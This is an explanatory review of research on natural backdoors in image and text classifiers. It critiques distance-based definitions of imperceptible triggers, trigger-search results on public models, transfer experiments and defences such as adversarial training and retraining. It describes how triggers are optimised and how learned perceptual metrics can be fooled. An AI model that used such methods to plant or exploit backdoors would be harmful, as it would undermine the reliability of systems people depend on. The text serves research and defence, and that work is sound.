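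The judgements also have to be independent. Nguyen and Tran collected 2,000 answers for each trigger, but only 25 of the images were altered. With the same design, a labelling test in which nobody changed a label would give 1,000 answers about altered images. These would support a label-change rate below 0.3% only if they were independent, and people tend to agree about the same sign. If they agreed completely, the test would amount to 25 independent judgements, which support an upper bound of only about 12%. A better design uses 300 different images and many different people.

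Careless answers make a perfect score unlikely. A person who clicks at random among ten labels gives a different label nine times out of ten, so if 2% of the answers are random, those answers alone produce a change rate of 1.8%. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of their original 400 participants because of how they answered on check images. Gaziv and Lee estimated each person's rate of random answers by occasionally showing a plain blue circle or triangle, and corrected the results for that rate.

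Another remedy is to measure how often labels change when the image is unchanged, and subtract that rate. This takes more judgements. If labels change 2% of the time both with and without the trigger, the tester needs about 1,060 judgements in each group to show with 95% confidence that the trigger adds less than one percentage point.

Even so, a test of this size is affordable. Reznik and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes with 203 judgements, or about 2 cents per judgement. At that rate, participant pay would cost about $6 for 300 judgements and about $42 for the larger test, which has two groups of 1,060 judgements.

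## Replacing the person with a distance

Tao and colleagues replace the human function with a distance because people cannot label images for every trigger a search tries. They represent each image as a set of numbers, measure how far the trigger moves those numbers, and take a short distance as a sign that people would keep the original label.

### The practical definition

Definition 3.5 introduces a regulation space with a metric, written (Z, Φ). Z is a set of descriptions of images, such as lists of pixel values, and Φ gives the distance between two descriptions. For any descriptions a, b and c, a metric has to satisfy three rules:

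- Φ(a, b) = 0 only if a = b;
- Φ(a, b) = Φ(b, a);
- Φ(a, c) ≤ Φ(a, b) + Φ(b, c).

Definition 3.6 keeps functionality and exploitability, but in place of human perception stability it has

Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

The function h turns an image into its description, and β (beta) is a small threshold. For the yellow square on a stop sign, h can leave the image as it is, and the distance Φ can count the pixels that differ. If β is 6% of the pixels, any sticker that covers less than 6% of the image meets the condition.

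Tao and colleagues call a model that meets this definition "vulnerable in the regulation space". The qualification matters because the tester chooses Z, Φ, h and β, and none of the three rules involves people. If h gives every image the same description, every distance is zero. Then g can replace each stop sign with a photograph of a speed-limit sign, and every accurate classifier is vulnerable in that space. The definition is useful only if the chosen distance is related to the labels people give.

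### Pixels, features and frequencies

Tao and colleagues sort 11 planted attacks on image classifiers into four categories, according to what they measure and with which norm:

| Description of the image | Norm | Planted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | L0 | Patch, dynamic, input-aware, composite |
| Pixels | L2 | Warp, invisible |
| Pixels | L-infinity | Blended overlay, reflection, stripes |
| Features | L2 | Colour filter, sunrise style |

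A patch changes a few pixels, possibly by a lot, so the L0 norm suits it. The limit is on the number of pixels where the mask is nonzero.

A slight warp alters almost every pixel, so it would count as a huge change under the L0 norm. The L2 norm gives a lower figure because most of the pixel changes are small.

The blended overlay mixes a cartoon or a random pattern into the whole picture. Tao and colleagues explain in the preprint that, for this category, the search limits the largest value in the mask. With a mask of 0.2, a black pixel under a white part of the pattern rises by 0.2 × 255 = 51 levels. No pixel can change by more than that, so limiting the mask also limits the L-infinity norm of the change.

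A colour filter changes every pixel, often by a large amount, so it is large under every pixel norm. Tao and colleagues therefore measure it by features that describe the picture's style. Their simplest example of h computes the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values. The grey image of nine pixels used earlier, with values from 50 to 130 in steps of 10, has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 25.8. A filter that halves each value and adds 60 changes these to 105 and 12.9. The L2 distance between these two pairs of numbers is √(15² + 12.9²), or about 19.8, while the L2 distance between the pixels is 59.4. In their searches, h is usually an existing encoder network, which produces many more numbers.

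The definition also allows new spaces. Tao and colleagues tried one based on frequencies, for which they knew of no planted attack. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, in which slow waves carry the broad shapes and fast waves carry the fine detail. The trigger changes the strengths of some waves, and the L1 norm adds up the absolute differences in strength. With β = 0.05, they found triggers that look like raindrops or ripples on water and consist mostly of fine detail.

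The 0.05 limit can't apply to a plain sum if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Brightening one pixel of a 32 by 32 image by one level out of 255 changes each of the 1,024 frequency values by 1/255, which adds up to about 4, or 80 times the limit. The sum must have been scaled, perhaps by averaging. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the units and the scaling.

### Every image, or the average image

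Definition 3.6 does not specify which images x stands for. This doesn't matter for an ordinary patch, because the mask is the same for every image and the trigger never changes more pixels than the mask covers. The effect of a warp, however, depends on the image: it hardly alters a photograph of a clear sky but alters a photograph of a printed page a great deal. If the limit had to hold for every possible image, one such photograph of a page could rule out the warp.

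The condition would be too loose if the limit had to hold only on average. With an average L2 limit of 10, a trigger could replace one ImageNet photograph in 20 with an unrelated one, typically at a distance of about 130, and still change each of the others by about 3.7.

The search comes closer to a limit on every image, because it uses a penalty that rises steeply near β:

penalty = k · (Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β)ᵇ, with b > 1

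If k = 1 and b = 10, for example, the penalty is about 0.001 for an image at half the limit, 1 for an image at the limit, and about 58 for an image at 1.5 times the limit. The search averages the penalty over the victim images. If that average is at most 1, no more than 1.7% of the images can be beyond 1.5 times the limit. Some images can still exceed the limit, so Tao and colleagues check after the search whether the trigger satisfies Definition 3.6.

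A clearer version of the condition would allow a stated share of exceptions within the class under attack:

P(Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β) ≥ 1 − γ, for x from the victim class y_v

If a distance below β guaranteed an unchanged label, this condition would imply human perception stability with the zero-one loss and the same γ.

### Where the limits come from

Tao and colleagues require a natural trigger to be no larger than the corresponding planted one, which makes the comparison between planted and natural backdoors fair. Anyone who counts a planted patch covering 6% of the image as a backdoor trigger has little reason to reject a natural patch of the same size.

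The rule is a weak substitute for human perception, though, because it adopts the sizes that earlier attackers chose, and they did not choose them by testing when people change their labels. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) compared the settings of published attacks and found patches that covered from 0.1% to 25% of the image. On a CIFAR-10 picture, that is from one pixel to a 16-by-16 block. In their own experiments, the size of the trigger affected the attack more than the share of poisoned training data did. This gives attackers a reason, unrelated to human perception, to enlarge the patch.

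The limits also differ among attacks that share a space and a norm. Under the L0 norm, Tao and colleagues compare against planted triggers that cover 2.8% of the image for the input-aware attack, 6% for the patch and dynamic attacks, and 50% for the composite attack. A new trigger that covers 20% of the image is too large if the tester calls it a patch but small enough if the tester calls it a composite. Definition 3.6 has only one β for each model and regulation space, and no rule for deciding which planted attack "corresponds" to a new trigger.

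The choice can determine whether a model counts as vulnerable. In one test on a strongly hardened ImageNet model, Tao and colleagues rejected the patch they found only because it was larger than the planted one.

### Small distances that change the label

The composite trigger, which replaces half of the picture, is the clearest example of what can go wrong. Its success rate on the 20 untampered CIFAR-10 models averaged 99.95% and never fell below 99.86%.

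In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the left half of the trigger resembles part of an aeroplane. If "aeroplane" was also the target class, the model gave an answer that many people might give. When Tao and colleagues retrained a model on patch triggers, the success rates of patch, dynamic and input-aware triggers fell below 27%, but the composite trigger's stayed at 100%. They suggest that composites may not depend on the low-level features that the retraining removed. A model that recognises real objects in the inserted half would give the same result. Without human labels for these pictures, the 99.95% is poor evidence of a backdoor.

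A distance can also be zero when the picture has become unrecognisable. Suppose h takes the mean and standard deviation of the pixels, and g rearranges the pixels in a fixed random order. The nine-pixel image still contains the values from 50 to 130, so its mean stays at 90 and its standard deviation at 25.8. Shuffling the pixels of a stop sign photograph produces coloured static that nobody could label, but Φ is still zero.

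An even simpler trigger defeats this h. It replaces each stop sign with one photograph of a speed-limit sign, adjusting the photograph's brightness and contrast until its mean and standard deviation match those of the stop sign. The distance is again zero, so this h accepts the replacement photographs that human perception stability was meant to exclude.

The problem arises because h gives different images the same description, even though Φ satisfies all three rules for descriptions. The resulting distance between images is a pseudometric, meaning that it can be zero for two images that are not identical. The actual search is less exposed to this problem because it restricts g to filters built from a single convolution, which can't rearrange pixels or insert a stored photograph. The distance should have ruled out those changes without this restriction.

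Pixel norms do not discard information in this way, but they also allow the label to change. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. For each digit, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to resemble it. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. They then asked 40 people to label a mix of edited and unedited digits, and counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of the people gave it the same new label.

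| L-infinity limit | Edited by | Edits that changed the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The L-infinity triggers that Tao and colleagues planted have sizes from 0.2 to 0.4, so limits of this order are not unusual. Edits that change the object in a photograph can also be small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, which changed the picture by an L2 distance of only 19, and turning a hermit crab into a strawberry took 22. Random noise with the same L2 norm was almost invisible.

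These edits were meant to change what people see. A trigger search is meant only to change the model's output, but it can change what people see by accident, because one way to make a model classify an image as a bird is to add something that looks like a bird. For example, the trigger that Tao and colleagues found on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, showed features of its target class.

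Even changes within a limit that researchers commonly treat as imperceptible can alter the label a person would give an image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of at most 8 levels out of 255 per pixel value. From a small study with people, they estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. The attack worked on each image separately and targeted a hardened model, so a single trigger found on an ordinary model would probably change fewer labels. Still, a 10% change rate would fail the stability condition with γ = 0.05.

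A loose limit can also mislead defenders. If they train a model to keep its answer under every change within β, and some of those changes turn a 3 into a 5, they are training it to give wrong answers. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 paper, describes this kind of failure, where the correct label changes but the model's output doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues found that when edits to a few pixels had changed the human label, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 80% of the time, while five hardened models agreed only 27% to 58% of the time.

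They also tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the digits edited by the program within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the digits edited by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

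Text has the same problem. Tao and colleagues measure many text triggers by the number of words inserted or replaced, and accept up to ten. But inserting the single word "not" into "I would recommend this film" changes its correct label. For triggers that rewrite a whole sentence, they suggest measuring fluency or counting grammatical errors. Those measures would show whether the new sentence reads well, but a fluent sentence can mean the opposite of the original.

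### Large distances that leave the label alone

A norm can just as easily be large when people still see the same object. If a filter brightens every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 40 levels, the L2 distance is about 61. That is more than three times the distance from the goldfinch to the pineapple, but people would still recognise the bird. The L0 distance is the largest possible, since every pixel has changed.

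Small movements can produce even larger distances. If a photograph of the same size consists of black and white vertical stripes, each eight pixels wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel switches one column in every eight between black and white. The L2 distance between the original and the shifted copy is about 137, slightly more than the typical distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs, but most people would not notice the shift. A slight warp has a similar effect wherever the picture contains sharp edges.

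A limit strict enough to exclude the pineapple therefore excludes many harmless filters, shifts and warps. A change that is large in pixels may be small in style, which is a good reason to use several regulation spaces. However, each additional space also allows new changes that would lead people to relabel the image, such as the rearranged pixels.

### A perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

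Tramèr and colleagues prove that no easy choice of distance can avoid both errors. They call a distance "aligned" with the human labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. They show that building such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people.

The proof uses one example of each class, plus one image that people cannot label. A new image is classified by measuring its distance to each of these examples. If the distance is aligned, the closest example always has the correct label, so the distance alone solves the whole task.

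Definition 3.6 requires slightly less than this, because it compares an image only with its own triggered version. But suppose a distance had a threshold β such that any two images were within β of each other exactly when people gave them the same label. The same set of examples would again produce a perfect classifier, because a new image would be within β of only the example from its own class.

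A threshold that never lets in a changed label is much easier to find. If β is close to zero, almost nothing passes, and whatever does pass keeps its label. But then the test misses the yellow square and most other visible triggers, which are the reason for preferring human perception stability to imperceptibility. A tester has to either let in some changed labels or miss some valid triggers.

### Distances learned from human judgements

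One way to reduce the errors is to fit the distance to people's answers. A widely used measure of this type is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It runs two images through a neural network trained for another task and compares the features inside the network. In slightly simplified notation, the formula in *GreedyPixel* (2025), a paper on adversarial attacks, is

LPIPS(x, x') = Σₗ wₗ · average over positions of ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x')‖²

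Here l is a layer of the network, and φₗ(x) is the list of normalised features at one position in that layer. The weight wₗ is fitted to human judgements. Suppose the features change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at one of a layer's four positions and stay the same at the other three. The squared difference is 2 at the changed position and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.5. With a weight of 0.3, this layer adds 0.15 to the total.

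The human judgements come from a dataset called BAPPS. According to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), it contains about 484,000 judgements, most of them about which of two distorted patches looks more like the original. In a second task, people see an original and a distorted patch and judge whether the two look the same.

DreamSim is a newer measure for larger differences, such as those in pose, colour or the number of objects. It combines the features of three large vision networks into one long list for each image. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, study distances of this type, which depend on the angle between two such lists:

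d(x, x') = √(1 − cos(angle))

Two lists that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1. The formula takes a square root because the third rule for metrics fails without it. For three lists at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, 1 − cos(angle) gives two steps of 0.29 each, which add up to less than the direct distance of 1. With the square root, the steps are 0.54 each, which add up to more than 1. Croce and colleagues call this distance a pseudometric, so here too different images can have a distance of zero.

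In tests, DreamSim chose the same image as people in 96.2% of cases on NIGHTS, the set of comparisons used to develop it, and in 73.1% of cases on BAPPS. Guessing on NIGHTS would match people's choices half the time.

Distance measures agree with people much less often when people judge one particular aspect of an image. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) collected about a million judgements of which image in a set of three differed most in a stated respect, such as colour, lighting, pose or background. Two people gave the same answer 67.5% of the time. LPIPS agreed with a randomly chosen person 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Both measures return a single number for each pair of images, regardless of which aspect people are asked to judge.

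Wang and colleagues then trained a model called TPIPS, which takes as a third input a written description of the respect in which images are being compared. Its agreement with people came within 2.8 percentage points of people's agreement with each other. On pictures from 17 image-processing programs that were not represented in its training data, the gap was 10 points.

Definition 3.6 needs a distance that gets the size of a change right, as well as the order, because β is a fixed amount. *UniSlider* (2026), a paper on image editing, notes that people who supply data for these measures say which image is closer but "never by how much". To test the amounts, the researchers edited pictures at four strengths, for example to make a scene look more like winter, and collected 538 judgements of which of two edits had changed the original more. DreamSim and TPIPS agreed best with people, followed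 by LPIPS and CLIP (one of the vision networks that DreamSim builds on). The distances also grew roughly in proportion to the change people perceived.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a threshold, but the study derived a separate scale of perceived change for each scene, so it does not show that a distance of 0.3 means the same amount of change in every picture. The right value may also vary between viewers and tasks. *CLPIPS* (2026), which adapts LPIPS to human rankings, concludes that existing measures still do not fully match task-specific and user-specific judgements.

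### Fooling the distance

Learned distances rely on neural networks, so they have adversarial examples too. Croce and colleagues altered the reference image in each comparison to try to reverse the measure's result, changing no pixel value by more than 4 levels out of 255. They also tested versions of CLIP that they had hardened with two methods of adversarial training, FARE and TeCoA, and then tuned on NIGHTS. The table shows how often each measure matched people's judgments.

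| Measure | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP hardened with FARE | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |
| CLIP hardened with TeCoA | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

Hardening barely reduced the measures' agreement with people on ordinary images and greatly increased it on attacked NIGHTS images. On attacked BAPPS images, however, even the hardened measures agreed with people less often than random guessing would. A measure that resists attacks on one kind of image may therefore not resist them on another.

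This weakness is a particular problem for a trigger search, which minimises both the loss towards the target class and the distance. It will exploit errors in the distance as readily as errors in the classifier. For example, it could start from a photograph of a speed-limit sign and add faint noise until the measure places the image close to a stop sign. The classifier would correctly label the image "speed limit", but the trigger would pass as a small change to the stop sign.

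Another experiment by Croce and colleagues makes this plausible. They used each measure to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. DreamSim identified 95.6% of these images. After changes of at most 8 levels, it identified 5.4% and matched 84.0% with harmless pictures, although their content was still clearly visible. A hardened CLIP model still identified 75.0%. The experiment shows only which labelled image was closest, not whether the distances would fall below a particular β.

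Using several measures makes such errors less likely. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality for its attacks, because individual measures can give conflicting results and optimisation can make their scores misleading. A tester could search with one measure and check the result with others. This would catch triggers that exploit a peculiarity of the first measure, but not errors that all the measures share.

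### Similarity and labels are different questions

Even a distance measure that nobody could fool, and that always agreed with people about similarity, would not solve the problem. A person might be shown a handwritten 3, the same 3 with 20 pixels changed so that it reads as a 5, and a 3 in someone else's handwriting. They may well judge the 5 more similar to the original, because nearly all of its pixels are the same, but they would group the two 3s together if asked to read the digits. A measure that matched their similarity judgment would then give the smaller distance to the change that alters the label.

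The human judgments behind these measures also don't show whether a changed image keeps its original label, because participants never had to name what was in a picture. They could judge one alternative closer to the original even if both kept its label or neither did. Even the BAPPS task in which people judge whether two patches look the same tests whether they notice a difference, which is closer to imperceptibility than to human perception stability.

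A tester could instruct TPIPS to compare two pictures only by the type of traffic sign they show, but other aspects of the pictures may still affect the score. Wang and colleagues found that TPIPS does not fully separate one aspect from another. When they used it to compare pictures by the number of objects, it gave a pair of ducks higher similarity scores with other pairs of ducks than with pairs of other things. The argument of Tramèr and colleagues also implies that if TPIPS could compare sign types without error, it would be a perfect sign classifier.

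People can at least help to set β. For each kind of trigger, a tester could make examples at five sizes, have people label 300 images at each size, and choose the largest size at which acceptably few labels change. At the 2 cents per judgement mentioned earlier, this would cost about $30. The resulting limit would apply only to that kind of trigger and that set of images. A search might still find an unusual trigger below the limit that changes the label people give, so people would also need to check the final trigger.

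## What the definition finds in models nobody tampered with

Tao and colleagues turned their practical definition into an automatic search, ran it on models that anyone can download, and found at least one natural backdoor in every model. Their results show that the triggers work and stay within the size limits. But they did not ask people to label the altered images, so the results don't show how many of the triggers also have human perception stability.

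### How the search works

Training adjusts a model's weights to suit a fixed set of images. The search instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the trigger. It looks for the trigger g that minimises

E[L(f(g(x)), y_t) + λ · penalty(x)], for x from the victim class y_v

The first term is the loss towards the target class. The second is the steep penalty on the size of the change, weighted by λ (lambda). At each step, the search calculates how a slight change to each number in the trigger would affect the total, then adjusts all the numbers a little to lower it.

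Suppose the penalty is the trigger's size as a share of the limit, raised to the tenth power. One trigger is at 90% of the limit and has a loss of 0.5, while another is at 110% and has a loss of 0.1. Their penalties are 0.35 and 2.59. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.85 and 2.69, so the search picks the trigger within the limit. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.53 and 0.36, and it picks the oversized one, so the size of a finished trigger still needs checking.

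Tao and colleagues first tried the search on models with planted backdoors. Most of the triggers it found closely resembled the planted ones. For two attacks, the triggers it found looked different but still had very high success rates.

A successful search shows that a trigger within the limit exists, but a failed search doesn't rule one out, because the search may have missed it.

### 54 models and 315 backdoors

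The study covered 40 image classifiers with 34 different designs. Half were ImageNet models, picked at random from the official PyTorch website, and half were CIFAR-10 models from two public code repositories. Tao and colleagues also searched 14 text classifiers. The total in the 2022 preprint is 56 because it includes two models that analyse computer code.

For each image model, they tried five or six random target classes for universal triggers, and three to five random pairs of victim and target classes for label-specific ones. They built most triggers from 300 images or fewer, then measured success on the test set.

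They found 315 natural backdoors. They also ran three existing scanners on the same models:

- *Neural Cleanse*, which looks for the smallest patch that produces the target label, found 24.
- ABS, which artificially stimulates neurons to find suspicious ones and then builds a trigger from them, found 53.
- DualTanh, which uses a more accurate way to count changed pixels during the search, found 65.

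These scanners found only patch backdoors, whereas the 315 include every category of trigger in the study. The comparison mostly shows the effect of searching for eleven kinds of trigger instead of one.

The total also depends on how often a trigger must succeed to count. Pairing 20 CIFAR-10 models with 11 kinds of trigger gives 220 combinations. The best universal trigger succeeded at least 50% of the time in 185 of them, and at least 80% of the time in 118.

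### Which triggers work

The table gives success rates on the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Trigger | Universal, average | Universal, lowest and highest model | Label-specific, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 99.95% | 99.86% to 100% | 99.96% |
| Invisible | 95.53% | 73.45% to 99.60% | 91.22% |
| Sunrise style | 89.78% | 74.12% to 98.08% | 96.64% |
| Patch | 88.31% | 75.89% to 95.54% | 94.52% |
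| Blended overlay | 86.39% | 61.34% to 99.91% | 94.67% |
| Dynamic | 83.58% | 59.10% to 97.96% | 89.22% |
| Reflection | 79.72% | 60.47% to 91.89% | 83.92% |
| Stripes | 68.65% | 39.32% to 86.31% | 73.45% |
| Colour filter | 67.99% | 29.51% to 94.41% | 68.31% |
| Input-aware | 57.73% | 37.46% to 82.08% | 46.99% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 31.50% | 18.90% to 46.38% | 44.50% |

The universal figures are averages of maxima, because Tao and colleagues report only the target class with the highest success rate for each model. If a patch succeeded 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 90% of the time for five targets, the model's entry would be 90%, although the mean is 46%. The preprint describes label-specific patches as generally less successful than universal ones, but their average in the table is higher, so the label-specific figures are probably maxima too.

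A maximum suits the definition, which requires only that some trigger exist. It also suits an attacker who will accept any wrong label, but it is too optimistic for one who needs a specific error, such as a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign.

The invisible triggers are probably the best evidence for natural backdoors that don't change how people label an image. The planted version hides a short string of text in the image as faint noise, and the natural triggers had to be no larger than that noise. The composite trigger has the highest success rate but is the least convincing evidence, because it replaces half the image.

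Tao and colleagues attribute the low success of warps to the absence of such twisted lines in real photographs. The search design may also have contributed. It imitates a warp with a convolution, which applies the same weights at every position, whereas a real warp shifts different parts of the picture in different directions. A search that adjusted the shifts directly would be a fairer test. Even with the convolution, the best label-specific warp on one model succeeded 60.76% of the time.

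On the same 20 models, the frequency-based triggers made the models assign an average of 89.40% of all test images to a single class. In the label-specific version of this test, the search failed for two of the five pairs of classes. Tao and colleagues had no planted trigger to compare with, so they had to choose the size limit themselves, and the 89.40% is meaningful only if that limit is reasonable.

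### A second search, on traffic signs

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a similar test, which optimised patches against a separate set of clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers, using pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. The patches came in three sizes and went either on the sign or in the top right corner of the background. Each attack was run five times per model.

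Patches of 48 by 48 pixels placed in the background had consistently high success rates. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels typically succeeded less than 20% of the time, though they did much better on some models. The larger patch covers 3.5% of the picture, well within the 6% that Tao and colleagues allow, so this supports their finding that effective patches exist for ordinary models.

The TrojAI researchers nevertheless reached a less alarming conclusion, because they compared natural triggers with planted ones of the same form. The planted triggers were small polygons on the sign, and the comparable patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign. Some patches for poisoned models reproduced the planted trigger. With these excluded, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always did. Clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable to the remaining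 patches.

These classifiers may have been harder to attack than those in the earlier study. Their training included adversarial examples, to varying degrees, and the patches had to work under effects such as simulated rain and fog. The lower success rates therefore don't contradict the earlier ones, but they show that a rate measured on clean CIFAR-10 pictures may not hold for a camera on a road.

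The TrojAI researchers think the large background patch works because the model treats it as the main sign in the picture. They tried pasting in black squares, random noise, and a real sign of a type the model had never learned. In the background, all three were much less effective than the optimised patch, so placing just any object there is not enough. They did not paste in a sign of the target class. If that had worked as well as the optimised patch, the model might have been classifying the wrong one of two signs, and people labelling the picture might also disagree about which sign to name.

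### Where the triggers come from

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They suspect that models trained on the same pictures learn the same low-level patterns, such as colours and textures, and that triggers exploit these patterns.

The researchers' main evidence is that triggers transfer between models. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tested them on five others with different designs. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest, a universal trigger that changes a picture's style, still changed the labels of around half the test images on three of the models.

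In another experiment, three models were each trained on a different random 80% of the training images. A patch built for one model succeeded 80.9% to 96.3% of the time on the other two, and the patches for all three were mostly blue. This suggests that the models all learned to associate blue with the target class. A person would not relabel an object because of a blue patch, so these look like natural backdoors.

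The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the data is the cause than it seems, because the selections overlap. Two random selections of 80% share, on average, 64% of all the images, which is four fifths of each selection. A stronger test would train one network design on two separately collected sets of photographs. If triggers transferred well within each set but poorly between them, the data would be the likely cause.

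The network's architecture also matters. Triggers built on two models from one family, such as VGG, generally worked better on other models in that family than on models outside it. But one label-specific patch worked on almost every model, which Tao and colleagues attribute to the data.

To study the training procedure, the researchers retrained one model several times, changing one setting each time, and tested their existing triggers on the retrained models. When the model processed fewer images per training step, the triggers' success fell by around 20%, but most still worked at least half the time. This test measures whether old triggers survive retraining. If an old trigger fails on a retrained model, that model may still have a different one, which only a new search would reveal.

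Accidental patterns in data can be very specific. The TrojAI researchers describe an imaginary classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base, and the classifier might then label the base a school, although any human analyst would still see a military site. In a real classifier of satellite images, they found that the error rate for military facilities was very different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. A model's accuracy can therefore depend on an irrelevant feature, but this finding doesn't yet give an attacker a trigger, because the researchers compared existing pictures without altering any.

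A single image repeated in the training data may also create an accidental backdoor. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) identified a birthday cake image as a possible accidental trigger in CC3M, a large set of captioned pictures from the web. The researchers adapted *Neural Cleanse* and recovered a trigger pattern for the cake from two models that match pictures to captions, one they had trained on CC3M and a public one trained on a larger collection, CC12M. They regard this as confirmation that such datasets contain unintentional backdoors. However, a search can find patterns that work on many ordinary models, so a recovered pattern does not prove that the cake caused the weakness. Retraining the model without the cake would test that directly.

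### A dog with a cat-like trigger

One of Tao and colleagues' transfer experiments raises the question of human labels most clearly. They trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, then searched it and a ResNet-50 for triggers that make the models classify images from class 5 as class 3 (dogs as cats, in the dataset's usual numbering). The trigger found in the vision transformer worked 80.40% of the time on that model and 72.40% of the time on the ResNet-50. Triggers found in the ResNet-50 rarely worked on the vision transformer.

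The ResNet-50's trigger consisted of random-looking pixels, but the vision transformer's showed features of the target class. The researchers think this is why the vision transformer's trigger transferred. That is plausible, since anything that looks like part of a cat should influence any competent cat classifier. But this explanation also weakens transfer as evidence for accidental patterns in the data, because a trigger can transfer simply by containing features the models are supposed to recognise.

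The success rates don't measure whether a person would still call the picture a dog. If the trigger is a patch within the 6% limit, it covers at most 61 of the 1,024 pixels, or roughly 8 by 8. A piece of cat that size in a corner would probably not change the label a person gives, but over the dog's face it could hide most of what distinguishes a dog from a cat in such a small picture. Asking people to label a few hundred dog pictures, both with and without the trigger, could settle the question.

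If most people still answered "dog", the trigger would meet the definition even though it resembles a cat. The model would be giving too much weight to a small piece of evidence, which is a real weakness. If many people answered "cat" or "cannot tell", the 80.40% would overstate how often the model was wrong.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training offers some protection. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet ResNet50 models that other researchers had adversarially trained against L2 changes of different maximum sizes. On the more weakly hardened models, patches within the size limit still succeeded more than 70% of the time. On the most strongly hardened model, the patch had to exceed the limit to work, but the model's accuracy fell from 75.80% to 56.13%, a loss few developers would accept.

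Results were less regular for triggers that change a picture's features. Their success rate was 20.00% on a model hardened against changes of up to 1.0, but 60.00% on one hardened against changes of up to 3.0. Tao and colleagues conclude that a model more resistant to adversarial examples is not necessarily more resistant to natural backdoors. However, there was only one model at each strength, and the search may have missed more effective triggers for the first.

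Adversarial training may also cause false alarms in programs that look for planted backdoors. In most rounds of the TrojAI programme, at least half of the competing teams' best detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The flagged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models, although not in every round. The researchers did not establish whether the flagged models had working triggers.

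### Retraining on the triggers themselves

A more targeted defence is to search for triggers during training, add them to images, and teach the model to label those images correctly. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model this way, once with patches and once with triggers that change features, and then searched the new models for triggers again.

| | Original model | Retrained on patches | Retrained on feature triggers |
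|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| Sunrise style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Retraining on patches lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, far less than strong adversarial training did. It also protected against dynamic triggers, which were not used in the retraining. But the sunrise style still succeeded 73.28% of the time, so a developer would need to retrain against several categories of trigger. The results come from a single model, and Tao and colleagues did not report retraining a model on both categories at once.

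It is not obvious that a defence should remove composite triggers. If half of a picture really shows an aeroplane, a model trained to ignore that half may become worse at recognising partly hidden aeroplanes.

Defences designed for planted backdoors did much worse. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the theory that a planted backdoor depends on them. It made no difference to natural patches. STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and flags the input if the model's prediction hardly changes, since a planted trigger tends to dominate whatever else is in the picture. It missed fewer than 20% of the images with universal natural patches on only 4 of the 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues attribute these failures to natural triggers using the same features as ordinary images. The Fine-pruning result fits this explanation, because removing inactive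 neurons leaves those features intact.

### Film reviews and stray words

The 14 text classifiers came from a popular public collection. Ten classify film reviews as positive or negative, and four sort news articles into four topics. For these models, a trigger is a short sequence of words inserted into the input.

A search can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel, so Tao and colleagues used two existing methods, PICCOLO and DBS, which give every word in the vocabulary a weight at each position in the trigger. The methods gradually shift the weight at each position towards a single word, so a position might start as a blend of thousands of words and end as "tomatoes".

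The word "tomatoes" was one of the triggers. Inserting it into the test reviews made an ordinary classifier label about 90% of them negative. If that figure includes reviews that were already negative, and these make up half the total, then about 80% of the positive reviews changed label. This is still a clear example of a natural backdoor, because readers would notice a stray "tomatoes", but it does not turn praise into criticism.

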